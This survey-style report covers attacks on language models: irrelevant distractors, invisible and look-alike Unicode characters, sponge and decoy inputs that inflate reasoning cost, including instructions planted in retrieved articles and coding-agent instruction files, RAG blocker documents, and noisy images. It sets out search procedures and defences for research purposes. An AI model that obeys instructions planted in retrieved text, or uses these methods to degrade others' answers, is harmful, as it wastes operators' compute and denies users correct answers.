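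Experiments in mathematics also suggest that irrelevant text does more harm when it resembles the relevant text. Akimitsu cites a 2023 study by Freda Shi and colleagues, which found that one irrelevant sentence sharply lowered accuracy in grade-school arithmetic. *†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) compared three kinds of related distractors in 3,685 altered math problems in Bangla. In a problem where a girl has 18 mangoes and gives away 10, the distractor might mention how many mangoes her brother has, how much each mango weighs, or that she considered buying five more but didn't. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the answers stayed the same. Quantities belonging to someone else, like the brother's mangoes, did the most harm. Models without extended reasoning had error rates of 46% to 94% on these problems, compared with 24% to 81% for extra properties and 27% to 86% for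 events that changed nothing.

But resemblance does not fully explain the drops in score. In NoisyBench, random documents lowered DeepSeek R1's score on MultihopRAG, a test with retrieved documents, from 70.0 to 41.0, while hard negatives lowered it only to 63.3. Random chats nearly halved Gemini's score on the retail customer service test. The useless rules in the logic puzzles have exactly the same form as the useful ones, and sharing a form made the records in Ghaffari's experiment harder to tell apart.

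How easily the model can rule out a distractor may matter more. In the logic puzzles, a rule is relevant only if it shares a name with the chain, so a model can discard the others by matching strings of characters. An economics student, by contrast, has to understand the problem to know whether a fact about taxes or wages affects the answer. This would also explain why similar names did little harm in Ghaffari's records, where the first name still identified the right person. No experiment has tested this directly. A test could add rules to the logic puzzles that mention items in the chain but can never apply, and include puzzles whose answer is "False".

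### Whether reasoning helps

Akimitsu detected no protection from step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped a model notice an irrelevant sentence and ignore it.

| Models | Clean accuracy | With red herring | Points lost | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
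| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

The differences in points lost are small enough to be chance, but they could also reflect a real advantage for reasoning. Models with no reasoning mode could plausibly lose anywhere from three points fewer to eight points more than those that reason by default. There are only five models in that group.

The last column, calculated from the others, is more favorable to reasoning. The best models had more correct answers to lose, yet they lost slightly fewer points than the others, so the red herring spoiled a smaller share of their correct answers. Akimitsu did not test whether this difference in shares is statistically reliable, and the groups also differ in size, age and training. The design isolates the effect of the red herring but not the effect of reasoning, because nobody assigned reasoning to models at random.

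In the Bangla experiment, the two reasoning models, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B, lost 14 to 20 points, while Qwen 2.5 3B, a very small model without extended reasoning, lost 41. Gemma 3 12B, the strongest model without extended reasoning, lost 23 or 24 points. That was about 30% of its clean score, compared with an average of less than 20% for Qwen 3 8B. This is consistent with reasoning giving partial protection, though the two models come from different developers. The reasoning models also used about five times as many tokens as the others. On one of the two problem sets, the distractors raised the average response of Qwen 3 4B from 2,068 tokens to 3,842. Akimitsu's red herrings, however, did not lengthen responses from the models that reason by default.

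Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens on noisy input. This pattern alone does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because hard problems tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers. When models could also call tools such as a search program and a calculator, their scores rose on clean input but fell when distractors were present. Lee and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes about what is relevant, which the model treats as established in later steps. Researchers have separately tested training models to ignore distractors as a defense.

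A better test of reasoning's effect would give the same model the same distractors with reasoning on and off, as Zhu and colleagues did with typos. They found that GPT-5.4 was more fragile with reasoning on, but this may not hold for distractors because, unlike typos, they don't damage the information the model needs.

Akimitsu tested the most recent large models in these experiments, all released before August 2026. Qwen3.7 Max was the most accurate, answering 79% of questions correctly across all versions, and was among the least affected by red herrings. Claude Sonnet 4 was even less affected, and its accuracy was close to the average. Islam and colleagues published their logic benchmark in November 2026 but tested only open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

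## Hidden and look-alike characters tested on commercial services

Unlike distractors, which readers can see, some attacks change what the model receives without changing what appears on screen. Computers store each character as a number, its Unicode code point, and a font supplies the shape to draw. Some code points have no visible shape, and some look the same as others. Tokenizers work from the code points, so two texts that look identical can reach the model as different tokens.

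*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) built attacks from four techniques that exploit this mismatch. The table shows each one applied to the word "the".

| Device | Stored characters | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| None | t, h, e | U+0074 U+0068 U+0065 |
| Invisible character | t, zero-width space, h, e | U+0074 U+200B U+0068 U+0065 |
| Look-alike letter | t, h, Cyrillic "е" | U+0074 U+0068 U+0435 |
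| Reordering codes | start right-to-left, e, h, t, stop | U+202E U+0065 U+0068 U+0074 U+202C |
| Deletion code | t, x, backspace, h, e | U+0074 U+0078 U+0008 U+0068 U+0065 |

All five versions look like "the" in software that obeys the codes. The word is normally a single token. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) put an invisible character after each letter, which turned the word into six tokens: "t", "h" and "e", each followed by a token for the invisible character.

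Hidden characters can also change the content that a model reads. Boucher and colleagues give the example of a sentence that appears on screen as "Send money to account 1234". Its digits are stored in reverse order after a right-to-left code, so a translation model produces a French sentence about account 4321. Deletion codes are harder to use because most programs don't copy deleted text, so the attacker usually has to send the encoded text to the model directly.

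### Searching for the most harmful places

Boucher and colleagues used a black-box search method, differential evolution, which improves a set of candidates over several rounds:

1. Create 32 candidates at random. Each is a list of numbers that specifies where to make the changes and which characters to use.
2. For each candidate, pick three others, a, b and c, and compute a + F(b − c), where F is a fixed weight. Copy some of the resulting numbers into the candidate to make a rival.
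3. Run the model on the rival, and keep it if it does at least as much damage as the candidate.
4. Repeat for up to ten rounds, then use the most harmful candidate.

If a, b and c place an invisible character at positions 12, 20 and 14, and F is 0.5, the rival places it at position 15. A full search takes about 350 queries. For translation, the program measures damage as the number of single-character edits between the original output and the new one.

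In an attack on an open English-to-French model from Facebook, the sentence "And I think about my father" shows how the damage can grow. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a reference translation.

| Invisible characters added | BLEU | French output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Correct |
| 1 | 19.3 | Contains "bout de course", roughly "end of the road" |
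| 2 | 12.4 | Mentions anxiety about body fat |
| 3 | 1.9 | An unrelated sentence about a person's soul |
| 4 | 1.9 | Mostly the word "parent", repeated |
| 5 | 0.9 | Mostly the word "Et", repeated |

The first invisible character split "about" into "a" and "bout", which is French for "end". One of the next two split "father" into "fat" and "her". The model apparently translated the fragments as words.

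Boucher and colleagues tested 500 sentences on this model and ran similar attacks on classifiers. They conclude that one change can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance and that three are enough to break most models. However, the effect of invisible characters varied by system.

| Task | Texts | Strongest result with up to five changes | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments (IBM) | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% | No effect |
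| Language inference, chosen label | 100 | 80.0% success | Effective |
| Finding names of people, places and so on | 500 | 90.2% success | No effect |
| Classifying emotions, chosen label | 500 | 79.2% success | No effect |

Boucher and colleagues think the three unaffected systems probably have tokenizers that discard the invisible characters. The success rates in the last three rows need to be compared with the rates for unaltered inputs. The language-inference attack tried to produce each of the three labels in turn, including the correct one, so it would succeed about 33% of the time with no changes. The test on names counted a success if the model gave the chosen label to any token, so a sentence that already named a person could count as a success for "person" without an attack.

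Hiding the model's confidence would have offered little protection. When the attacker saw only the label the model chose, attacks on language inference succeeded 79.6% of the time.

The commercial tests were smaller. Boucher and colleagues attacked Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translation service with 20 sentences each, and Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, with 50. They limited the translation searches to three rounds because each query cost money. The attacks degraded all three services, and the sentences built against one translation service also worked on the other. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used similar encodings to manipulate Google and Bing search results.

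### Newer models and much larger doses

These experiments predate today's chatbots, which were trained on far more irregular text. Zhuo and colleagues tested newer models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They inserted one to three invisible characters after every visible one, far more than Boucher's one to five changes per sentence.

| Model | Clean accuracy | One per character | Three per character |
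|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 95.6% | 57.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 94.1% | 43.4% | 2.6% |

Larger models did better on the altered problems than smaller ones from the same family, and Llama models solved very few of them. Longer inputs made the damage worse. With reasoning off and a long, irrelevant introduction, Qwen3-30B solved 93.2% of the clean problems but only 5.2% of those with one invisible character after each visible one.

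Broken-up tokens explain little of this drop in accuracy. In a control experiment, Zhuo and colleagues fed the problems to Qwen3-30B one character per token, without adding anything, and its accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%. The added characters therefore caused most of the drop. Visible asterisks caused losses comparable to those from invisible characters. Telling the model to remove the added characters raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0% with reasoning off, and adding a worked example raised it to 78.8%.

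The extra tokens can also push part of the input past the limit of a model that reads only a certain amount of text. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), a limit of 512 tokens truncated 5.2% of clean texts but 99.4% of those with zero-width spaces. Truncation may partly explain a result in *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026), which tested Laya, an open model that chooses among fixed options and also reads 512 tokens. One version of Laya lost 72% of its correct answers when a zero-width space was added after every character, and across the paper's tests the loss grew with the number of tokens.

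### Chatbots and programming interfaces

In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) tested all four methods on OpenAI's models through the company's paid interface. They asked the models whether each of 300 pieces of JavaScript code matched its description. The table shows the share of correct answers when 20% or 100% of the characters were altered. For look-alikes, the 20% and 100% refer only to characters that have an exact double.

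| Device | GPT-3.5, 20% | GPT-3.5, 100% | GPT-4o, 20% | GPT-4o, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 46.3% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Invisible characters | 66.3% | 56.7% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Deletions | 34.7% | 11.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Look-alikes | 84.0% | 64.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o answered "no" to nearly all the altered code. Its scores collapsed because the correct answer was always "yes", so they can't show whether it understood the code less well or just shifted toward answering "no". Wen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a check for unusual characters. "No" may also have been a reasonable answer, because code with reversed or look-alike letters often won't run as described.

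More recently, in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tried to create homework questions that students could read but the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini would get wrong. Ordinary look-alike characters mostly failed. The chatbots recognized well-known textbook problems even with many letters altered, and answered them correctly.

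Alexander and colleagues therefore exploited that familiarity by changing a detail of the problem and writing the new detail with a rare look-alike character that the chatbots did not recognize. One textbook puzzle asks how to measure out four gallons of water starting with an 8-gallon jug. They replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. A human reader would see a question about a 6-gallon jug, but Gemini solved the familiar 8-gallon puzzle.

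The experimenters eventually fooled both chatbots on all 69 questions, after an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini. These numbers overstate the effect of the look-alikes, because they kept trying until the chatbot failed and did not measure how often it failed on the revised questions in normal type. The smallest number of altered characters was zero for both chatbots, which suggests that some revised questions fooled the chatbots without any look-alikes.

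The weakness persists in a narrower form. Current models can often understand text with scattered look-alike characters, but dense invisible characters still badly degrade the performance of some open models, and a well-chosen digit can mislead a commercial chatbot. None of these retests measured how much accuracy the strongest 2026 models lose under a search like Boucher's.

Tests on live services, unlike tests on downloaded models, include whatever the operator does to the text before the model reads it. An operator could strip invisible characters with one line of code, and laboratory results would then not show how the service behaves. The 2021 attacks show that Google and Microsoft were not filtering their input enough. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), which studies hidden instructions rather than lost accuracy, found that invisible characters could still influence GPT-5.2 and several Claude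 models. But an outsider cannot tell whether a wrong answer comes from the model or from a filter, as the GPT-4o result illustrates, and the operator can change either one at any time.

### What normalizing the text can repair

An obvious defense against all these attacks is to normalize the text, meaning convert it to a standard form, before it reaches the tokenizer. This works almost perfectly against some of them. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) tested normalization on nine detectors of AI-written text. Zero-width characters had made one detector flag 98.5% of human-written documents as AI-written. Normalization reduced that rate to 1.0% and made 97% of the altered documents byte-for-byte identical to the originals.

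Look-alikes are harder to reverse. Unicode's standard conversions turn decorative letters into plain ones, but as *Stringalign* (2026) explains, they do not merge look-alikes such as Latin and Cyrillic "a", which are separate letters. The cleaning program therefore needs a table of substitutions. Shill and Nandi's table of 47 pairs reversed 61.8% of the swaps, which restored detection to between 86% and 104% of its original level. Unicode's full list of confusable characters reversed 98.0% of them but failed to restore detection, and it made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human writing.

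Reordering and deletion codes require a different repair, in which the program applies the codes as a screen would before discarding them. If a filter only removes the backspace from the altered "the", the hidden "x" stays and the model receives "txhe". If it only removes the right-to-left codes, the model receives "eht".

As a more general defense, Boucher and colleagues converted each text to an image and used character-recognition software to read it back. This stopped all attacks based on invisible characters, reordering and deletion, and most of those based on look-alikes. However, the software sometimes misread ordinary text, which lowered the translation model's BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%.

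Normalization can also damage legitimate text. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes the cleaning of scanned books, notes that the zero-width space marks possible word and line breaks in Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Japanese. The project removes it anyway, because scanning software inserts it inconsistently. Persian spelling uses a related character, the zero-width non-joiner, inside many words, so deleting it misspells them.

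The cleaning procedure in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) removes accents, which would turn both the French words "péché" (sin) and "pêche" (peach) into "peche". A table that converts every Cyrillic "а" to a Latin one would corrupt all Russian text in the same way a look-alike attack does. Converting letters only in words that mix alphabets would leave Russian text unchanged, but it would miss an English word such as "cope", which an attacker can write entirely in Cyrillic letters.

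Unicode's more aggressive standard conversion can also damage English text. It turns 2⁵ into 25, which changes the answer to a mathematics problem. *Data interference* (2025) gives the similar loss of subscripts as a reason specialists call such conversions "destructive". A service that handles one language and little mathematics can clean its input easily, but one that accepts any text has to decide which characters to keep.

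### Documented malicious use

Criminals have used hidden and look-alike characters against filters. Boucher and colleagues mention their occasional use in spam and phishing, and in 2018 developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed zero-width characters in sextortion emails. Alexander and colleagues cite research on the use of look-alike letters in tweets to get hate speech past social media filters. In these cases the sender wants the filter to make one particular error, which is to treat a harmful message as harmless.

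None of these works documents anyone using hidden characters to make a language model give other people worse answers. The closest proposals are defensive. For example, Zhuo and colleagues suggest adding invisible characters to online exam questions so that a student who pastes a question into a chatbot gets a poor answer.

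## Inputs that delay an answer or prevent a usable one

Hidden characters split words into more tokens, which increases the computation the model needs. Some attacks are designed to increase computation so that an answer arrives late or costs too much. Others leave the user with no usable answer.

Ordinary denial-of-service attacks flood a server with requests. An attack on a model can instead make each request take much more computation, as Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. Limits on the number or size of requests may not stop such an attack.

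### Why longer responses cost more

A model reads a prompt in one pass but needs another pass for every token it writes. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens of working, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

C ≈ κ (L_in + L_r + L_out)

where the three lengths are the tokens in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and κ is the cost per token.

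Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens and its answer has 200, and an attack raises the reasoning from 1,000 tokens to 10,000. The speed and price below are illustrative.

| | Normal | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,200 | 10,200 | 8.5 times |
| Time at 100 tokens per second | 12 seconds | 102 seconds | 8.5 times |
| Price at $10 per million tokens written | 1.2 cents | 10.2 cents | 8.5 times |
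| Comparisons with earlier tokens | 1.3 million | 57 million | 43 times |

The last row grows faster because the attention mechanism compares each new token with all the tokens before it. Writing n tokens takes about n × L_in + n²/2 comparisons. The rest of the work is the same for every token, so the total computation for the response grows by a factor of between 8.5 and 43.

This cost falls on the company running the service if users pay a flat subscription, or directly on a developer who pays by the token. Other users may also have to wait longer for their answers.

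### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples* (2020), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for short inputs that make a model use as much time and energy as possible. One way is to use text that splits into more tokens. For example, "Athazagoraphobia" takes 4 tokens, the misspelling "Athazagoraphpbia" takes 7, and "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", which is the same length, takes 16. An input can also make the model write more, since a translation system keeps writing until it produces an end marker.

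Shumailov and colleagues used an evolutionary search, as in FlipJev. Each round kept the 10% of strings that used the most computing resources, then made new strings by joining the left part of one to the right part of another and changing some words at random. The white-box version used the model's internals to estimate the number of operations, while the black-box version needed only measurements of time or energy.

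The table shows the white-box results on a graphics card, as multiples of the figures for natural text of the same length.

| Task | Characters | Time, random text | Time, sponge | Energy, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 50 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC) | 50 | 10.2 | 20.6 | 26.6 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| English to German, older model | 15 | 1.5 | 24.2 | 27.8 |
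| English to German, newer model | 15 | 1.2 | 26.5 | 30.8 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 26.4 |

Random text also breaks into many tokens, but it barely slowed translation into German. Most of the delay in that task probably came from strings that made the model write very long translations. On the pronoun task, where the model does not write text, random strings caused about half the slowdown.

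The strings were much less effective on other models. Those found on one English-to-German system slowed three other translation systems by factors of 1.6 to 3.3, while a white-box attack slowed the original system by a factor of 43.

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, guided only by its response times. Over about 200,000 queries, including tests, they found 50-character inputs that took up to 6 seconds to translate, while natural text took 1 millisecond. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

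The 6-second delay is better evidence than the 6,000-fold ratio, because Azure's baseline of 1 millisecond is suspiciously fast. The open translation models in the same paper needed about 50 to 250 milliseconds for natural text. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that Azure was reusing stored translations, which could explain the low baseline.

### Decoy problems in retrieved text

Sponge examples are mostly gibberish that the attacker submits directly. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) instead slows down answers to other people's questions. The attacker adds a decoy problem, which takes a lot of reasoning to solve, to a web page or file that an assistant will retrieve. The user's question doesn't change, and the attacker wants the answer to stay correct so that nobody notices.

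Problems that are hard for people are not always the best decoys. Three reasoning models used an average of 8,923 tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but 21,080 on a Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues suggest that puzzles with many small, checkable steps lead a model to keep checking and backtracking. Most of their tests used Markov decision processes, exercises in which the solver calculates the long-run value of a set of states from their rewards.

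The altered text must also tie the decoy problem to the answer so that the model solves it. One test question was what year the first human landed on Mars. With an ordinary encyclopedia article, the model used 384 tokens and answered that nobody has. The altered article included instructions to solve a Markov problem first and to include the word "true" in the answer if the result was above 7. With that article, the model used 10,624 tokens and still answered that nobody has.

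Kumar and colleagues released the paper in February 2025 and later added newer models. In their largest test, they inserted a general-purpose decoy into the source text for nine models. The table shows results for six of these models on FreshQA and SQuAD, two sets of factual questions.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, FreshQA | Reasoning tokens, SQuAD | Accuracy, FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 91% → 95% |
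| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 89% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 84% → 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 76% → 72% |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 78% → 83% |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 60% → 60% |

The multipliers depend heavily on how much reasoning the original question needed. The decoy added about 6,600 tokens to o1's reasoning on FreshQA, a 13-fold increase, and about 7,300 on SQuAD, a 46-fold increase. The number of added tokens is therefore a better guide to the extra computation.

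The answers did not always stay correct. On 50 murder mysteries, Claude 3.7's accuracy fell from 80% to 66%, although Gemini 2.5's rose from 58% to 66%. The sample is small, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

The attack became stronger when a language model wrote new decoy problems based on the most successful earlier ones. GPT-5's average on FreshQA rose from about 3,600 tokens to 11,900, and its accuracy was 80%, compared with 86% without an attack.

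Kumar and colleagues also hid decoys in files that coding agents read. A poisoned instruction file made Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 each write about four times as many tokens in total, and made OpenCode with Kimi K2.6 write more than ten times as many. The finished programs still passed all their tests.

The paper concludes that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. GPT-5 also used more tokens than o3-mini, but only about half as many as the older o1, so the trend for OpenAI's models depends on which older model GPT-5 is compared with.

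Three commercial or open-source detectors of malicious prompts did not flag the decoys. Kumar and colleagues then had GPT-4o remove irrelevant text from the retrieved material. With the general-purpose decoy, reasoning stayed about six times as long as normal and accuracy fell to zero. With a decoy that the attacker had tied to the subject of the text, filtering removed the delay but cut accuracy from 60% to 30%. Paraphrasing the material removed the delay caused by the general-purpose decoy, with 50% accuracy. With the subject-specific decoy, reasoning was still 1.5 times as long as normal after paraphrasing, and accuracy was 40%. These accuracies are all multiples of ten, so the samples were probably small.

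### Short puzzles for current reasoning models

An attacker with a chatbot account can also directly send a problem that takes a lot of computation to answer. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that cause long reasoning. To evaluate the puzzles, they trained a small network to predict response length from an open model's internal state. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds. Running the target model on every candidate would have slowed the search as the puzzles improved, because one strong puzzle took 191 seconds to answer.

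The table gives the average number of tokens that three commercial models wrote in response to different inputs.

| Input | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 401 | 1,232 | 781 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 |
| OverThink decoys | 10,754 | 11,301 | 5,415 |
| Puzzles from the untrained attacker | 19,328 | 4,785 | 15,580 |
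| Puzzles from the trained attacker | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 |

Training lengthened the responses by 28% to 42%. Most of the length therefore came from simply asking a model to invent a difficult puzzle, which an attacker could do without any optimization.

The two papers report conflicting results on which attack is stronger. Liu and colleagues found that OverThink's decoys produced fewer tokens than ReasoningBomb on average across ten models, though more on GPT-5. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb lengthened o1's reasoning by a factor of only about 1.1. The different settings probably explain much of the conflict. A puzzle sent on its own is the user's request, but a model can ignore the same puzzle inside a retrieved article unless the text gives it a reason not to.

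*Inducing Overthink* (2026) uses a genetic search to alter the logic of existing math problems. The altered problems made responses up to 26.1 times as long on the MATH benchmark, and those found with a small model also lengthened the responses of large commercial models. CatAttack also lengthened responses by adding irrelevant sentences, which leave the problem solvable. A problem with a missing or contradictory premise may have no correct answer, so a long response to it is not clearly a malfunction.

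### Token limits and timeouts

The simplest defense is to stop a response when it becomes too long. To limit the computing resources any one request can use, Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring how much normal inputs use before launch, setting a threshold, and returning an error message when a request exceeds it.

Liu and colleagues simulated the effect on a server where 10% of the requests were attacks and the rest were short factual questions.

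| Token limit | Normal requests per minute, no attack | Normal requests per minute, under attack | Computing time used by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27% |
| 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43% |
| 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57% |
| 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64% |

A tight limit roughly halved the loss of capacity. The attacks replaced a tenth of the normal requests, so the rate would have fallen by 10% even if the attacks had needed little compute. The imbalance would be smaller on a service whose ordinary users ask difficult questions.

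A tight token limit harms those users, and no single limit separates their requests from attacks. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 18,136 tokens on the competition problems, so a limit of 8,000 would cut off many legitimate answers. The same limit would not stop a typical OverThink attack on GPT-5, which used about 3,600 reasoning tokens.

Because the reasoning comes first, a model that reaches its token limit may not have started to answer. For the request that grew to 10,000 reasoning tokens, a limit of 4,000 would save more than 6,000 tokens. But the user would get no answer after 40 seconds, instead of a correct answer after 102 seconds. Kumar and colleagues note that users may pay for these incomplete or empty responses.

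Timeouts have the same drawback, and they also depend on how busy the server is. If the timeout includes time spent in a queue, an ordinary request can expire while waiting behind an attack. Agents that take many steps are even harder to protect. *OTora* (2026) points out that an attack can stay under a per-step limit by making the agent take more steps.

*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) studies attacks that make a model loop persistently or reflect excessively. A program that detects a loop can stop the response with little risk of losing a useful answer, but long reflection may still lead to one.

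Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, so that text from a web page can't raise it. They did not test this. Such a budget would limit the model's reasoning on a simple question, but a model that solved the decoy problem first could use up the budget before reaching the question.

### Documents that make a system decline to answer

An attacker can also prevent an answer without making the model work longer. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) attacked retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. They added a single "blocker" document to the database for each question they wanted to stop the system from answering. A business might use a blocker document to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary.

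A blocker has to meet two conditions. First, the system must retrieve it. Retrieval systems turn questions and documents into vectors and pick the documents closest to the question, and this one picked the top five. Shafran and colleagues therefore began each blocker with the question itself. The system retrieved more than 97% of the blockers for their own questions and none for a different question.

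The blocker must then suppress the answer even though the other four documents are genuine and may contain it. The rest of the blocker was a string of 50 tokens, found as follows:

1. Start with 50 exclamation marks.
2. Pick a position at random and try 32 replacement tokens there.
3. Put each version in the database, ask the question, and compare the response with a refusal such as "I don't know. The context does not provide enough information".
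4. Keep the version whose response is most similar to the refusal, and repeat.

The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries per blocker, and needed no access to the model's weights or training data. Because the model reads retrieved documents as part of its prompt, a document added long after training can change the response, and deleting that document removes the attack.

The blocker documents suppressed 28% to 73% of the answers the system had given before, across six small open models, two databases and three kinds of refusal. Shafran and colleagues also tried a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and reply with the refusal. This often worked better, but it depends on the model obeying commands in retrieved text.

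Each blocker was specific to one question and largely specific to one model. Blockers made for the small models suppressed at most 13% of answers from larger or commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers optimized directly against GPT-4o worked on one question out of ten, and those optimized against GPT-4o mini worked on three out of ten. These models are now old, and the samples are very small.

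When the question was reworded, the system still retrieved most blockers, but they suppressed only 2% to 16% of the answers. Their gibberish also made them easy to detect by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Perplexity averaged 291 for blockers and 16 for genuine documents. Retrieving ten documents instead of five weakened the attack, reducing suppression from 66% to 51% on Llama-2-7B.

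### Images that make the next word uncertain

Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), in *Adversarial Confusion Attack*, altered images instead of text to make models that read both produce incoherent or false descriptions. The attack is untargeted and maximizes the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

H(p) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The attack counts only the 50 most likely tokens, so the maximum is ln 50, or about 3.9. If δ is the change to the image x, and p_j gives the probabilities from model j, the problem for J models is

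choose δ to maximize (1/J) Σ_j H(p_j(x + δ)), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack follows the gradient for 50 small steps, and if a value moves past the limit, the attack brings it back within it.

Hoscilowicz and Janicki tested attacks on a screenshot of a website, using four small open models. The best attack raised entropy to an average of 5.1 times the higher of two baselines (the original image and random noise) when changes to the image were effectively unlimited (ε = 1), and 2.3 times when they were too small to see (ε = 0.01). On models that the search had not used, the best averages were 1.65 and 1.13.

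The model may say that it cannot see the image, give a vague or slightly wrong description, switch languages, confidently describe things that are not there, or get stuck repeating itself. High entropy at the first token does not always lead to one of these failures, because a model can be unsure how to begin a description and still get it right.

Some of the heavily altered images also fooled commercial models. GPT-5.1 described a soccer match, and o3, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro also invented scenes. Gemini 3.0 correctly called the image corrupted or static, and Grok 4 treated it as a jailbreak and refused to help. None of the invisible changes worked on any commercial model.

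The successful images were mostly visible noise, so the attack had destroyed the content the model was supposed to describe. The model erred by inventing a scene instead of reporting the noise. Hoscilowicz and Janicki do not report how the commercial models responded to ordinary random noise. That comparison would show whether the search mattered.

Researchers have suggested that website owners could use a visible patch of noise to keep AI agents out. A patch covering about 9% of a screenshot tripled entropy on the open models used to design it, but the tests on commercial models altered the whole image rather than just a patch.

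## Benchmark surveys and the scores they report

Most of the experiments so far tested a few models, and each experiment used its own perturbations, so their results can't show which models are more robust or how much an ordinary typo lowers performance. Benchmark surveys give many models the same altered questions. NoisyBench did this with irrelevant documents and chats, and other surveys cover a wider range of changes. The surveys' scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the changes and graded the answers.

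### Attacks frozen into a test

GLUE was a standard collection of language-understanding tests when BERT was new. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned five GLUE tasks into AdvGLUE, a fixed set of 4,978 test items. They used 14 attack methods, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack, a misspelling program called TextBugger, automatic paraphrasing and the addition of random web addresses. They also included questions that people had written to fool earlier models.

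The automatic searches ran against three stand-in models built on BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues kept an altered text only if all three models got it wrong, and dropped word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. These filters and a check by human annotators removed about 90% of the candidates. Researchers could then run the finished test on other models without searching again.

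| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (Large) | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA (Large) | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa (Large) | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 (Large) | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa (Large) | 92.7 | 60.9 |

ELECTRA had the best clean score but the second-worst score on AdvGLUE, so clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. It scored only 23% on one inference task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%. ELECTRA was not among the stand-in models used to create the attacks, so it must share some of those models' mistakes, which is good evidence that the attacks transfer between models.

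The gap between the columns doesn't measure how much the attacks hurt performance on typical text. The GLUE score covers ordinary items, while most AdvGLUE items were included because they had already fooled three models. Some AdvGLUE items have no clean version. DeBERTa scored 75% on the items with typos but 23% on those from ANLI, a set of inference questions. The 23% reflects hard questions more than perturbed ones, because people wrote the ANLI questions to defeat earlier models.

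### The performance drop rate

AdvGLUE alters the text that a model has to classify. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) alters the instruction instead, such as a request to label a review positive or negative. One altered instruction can degrade the answers to every item that follows it, so this attack resembles a universal suffix.

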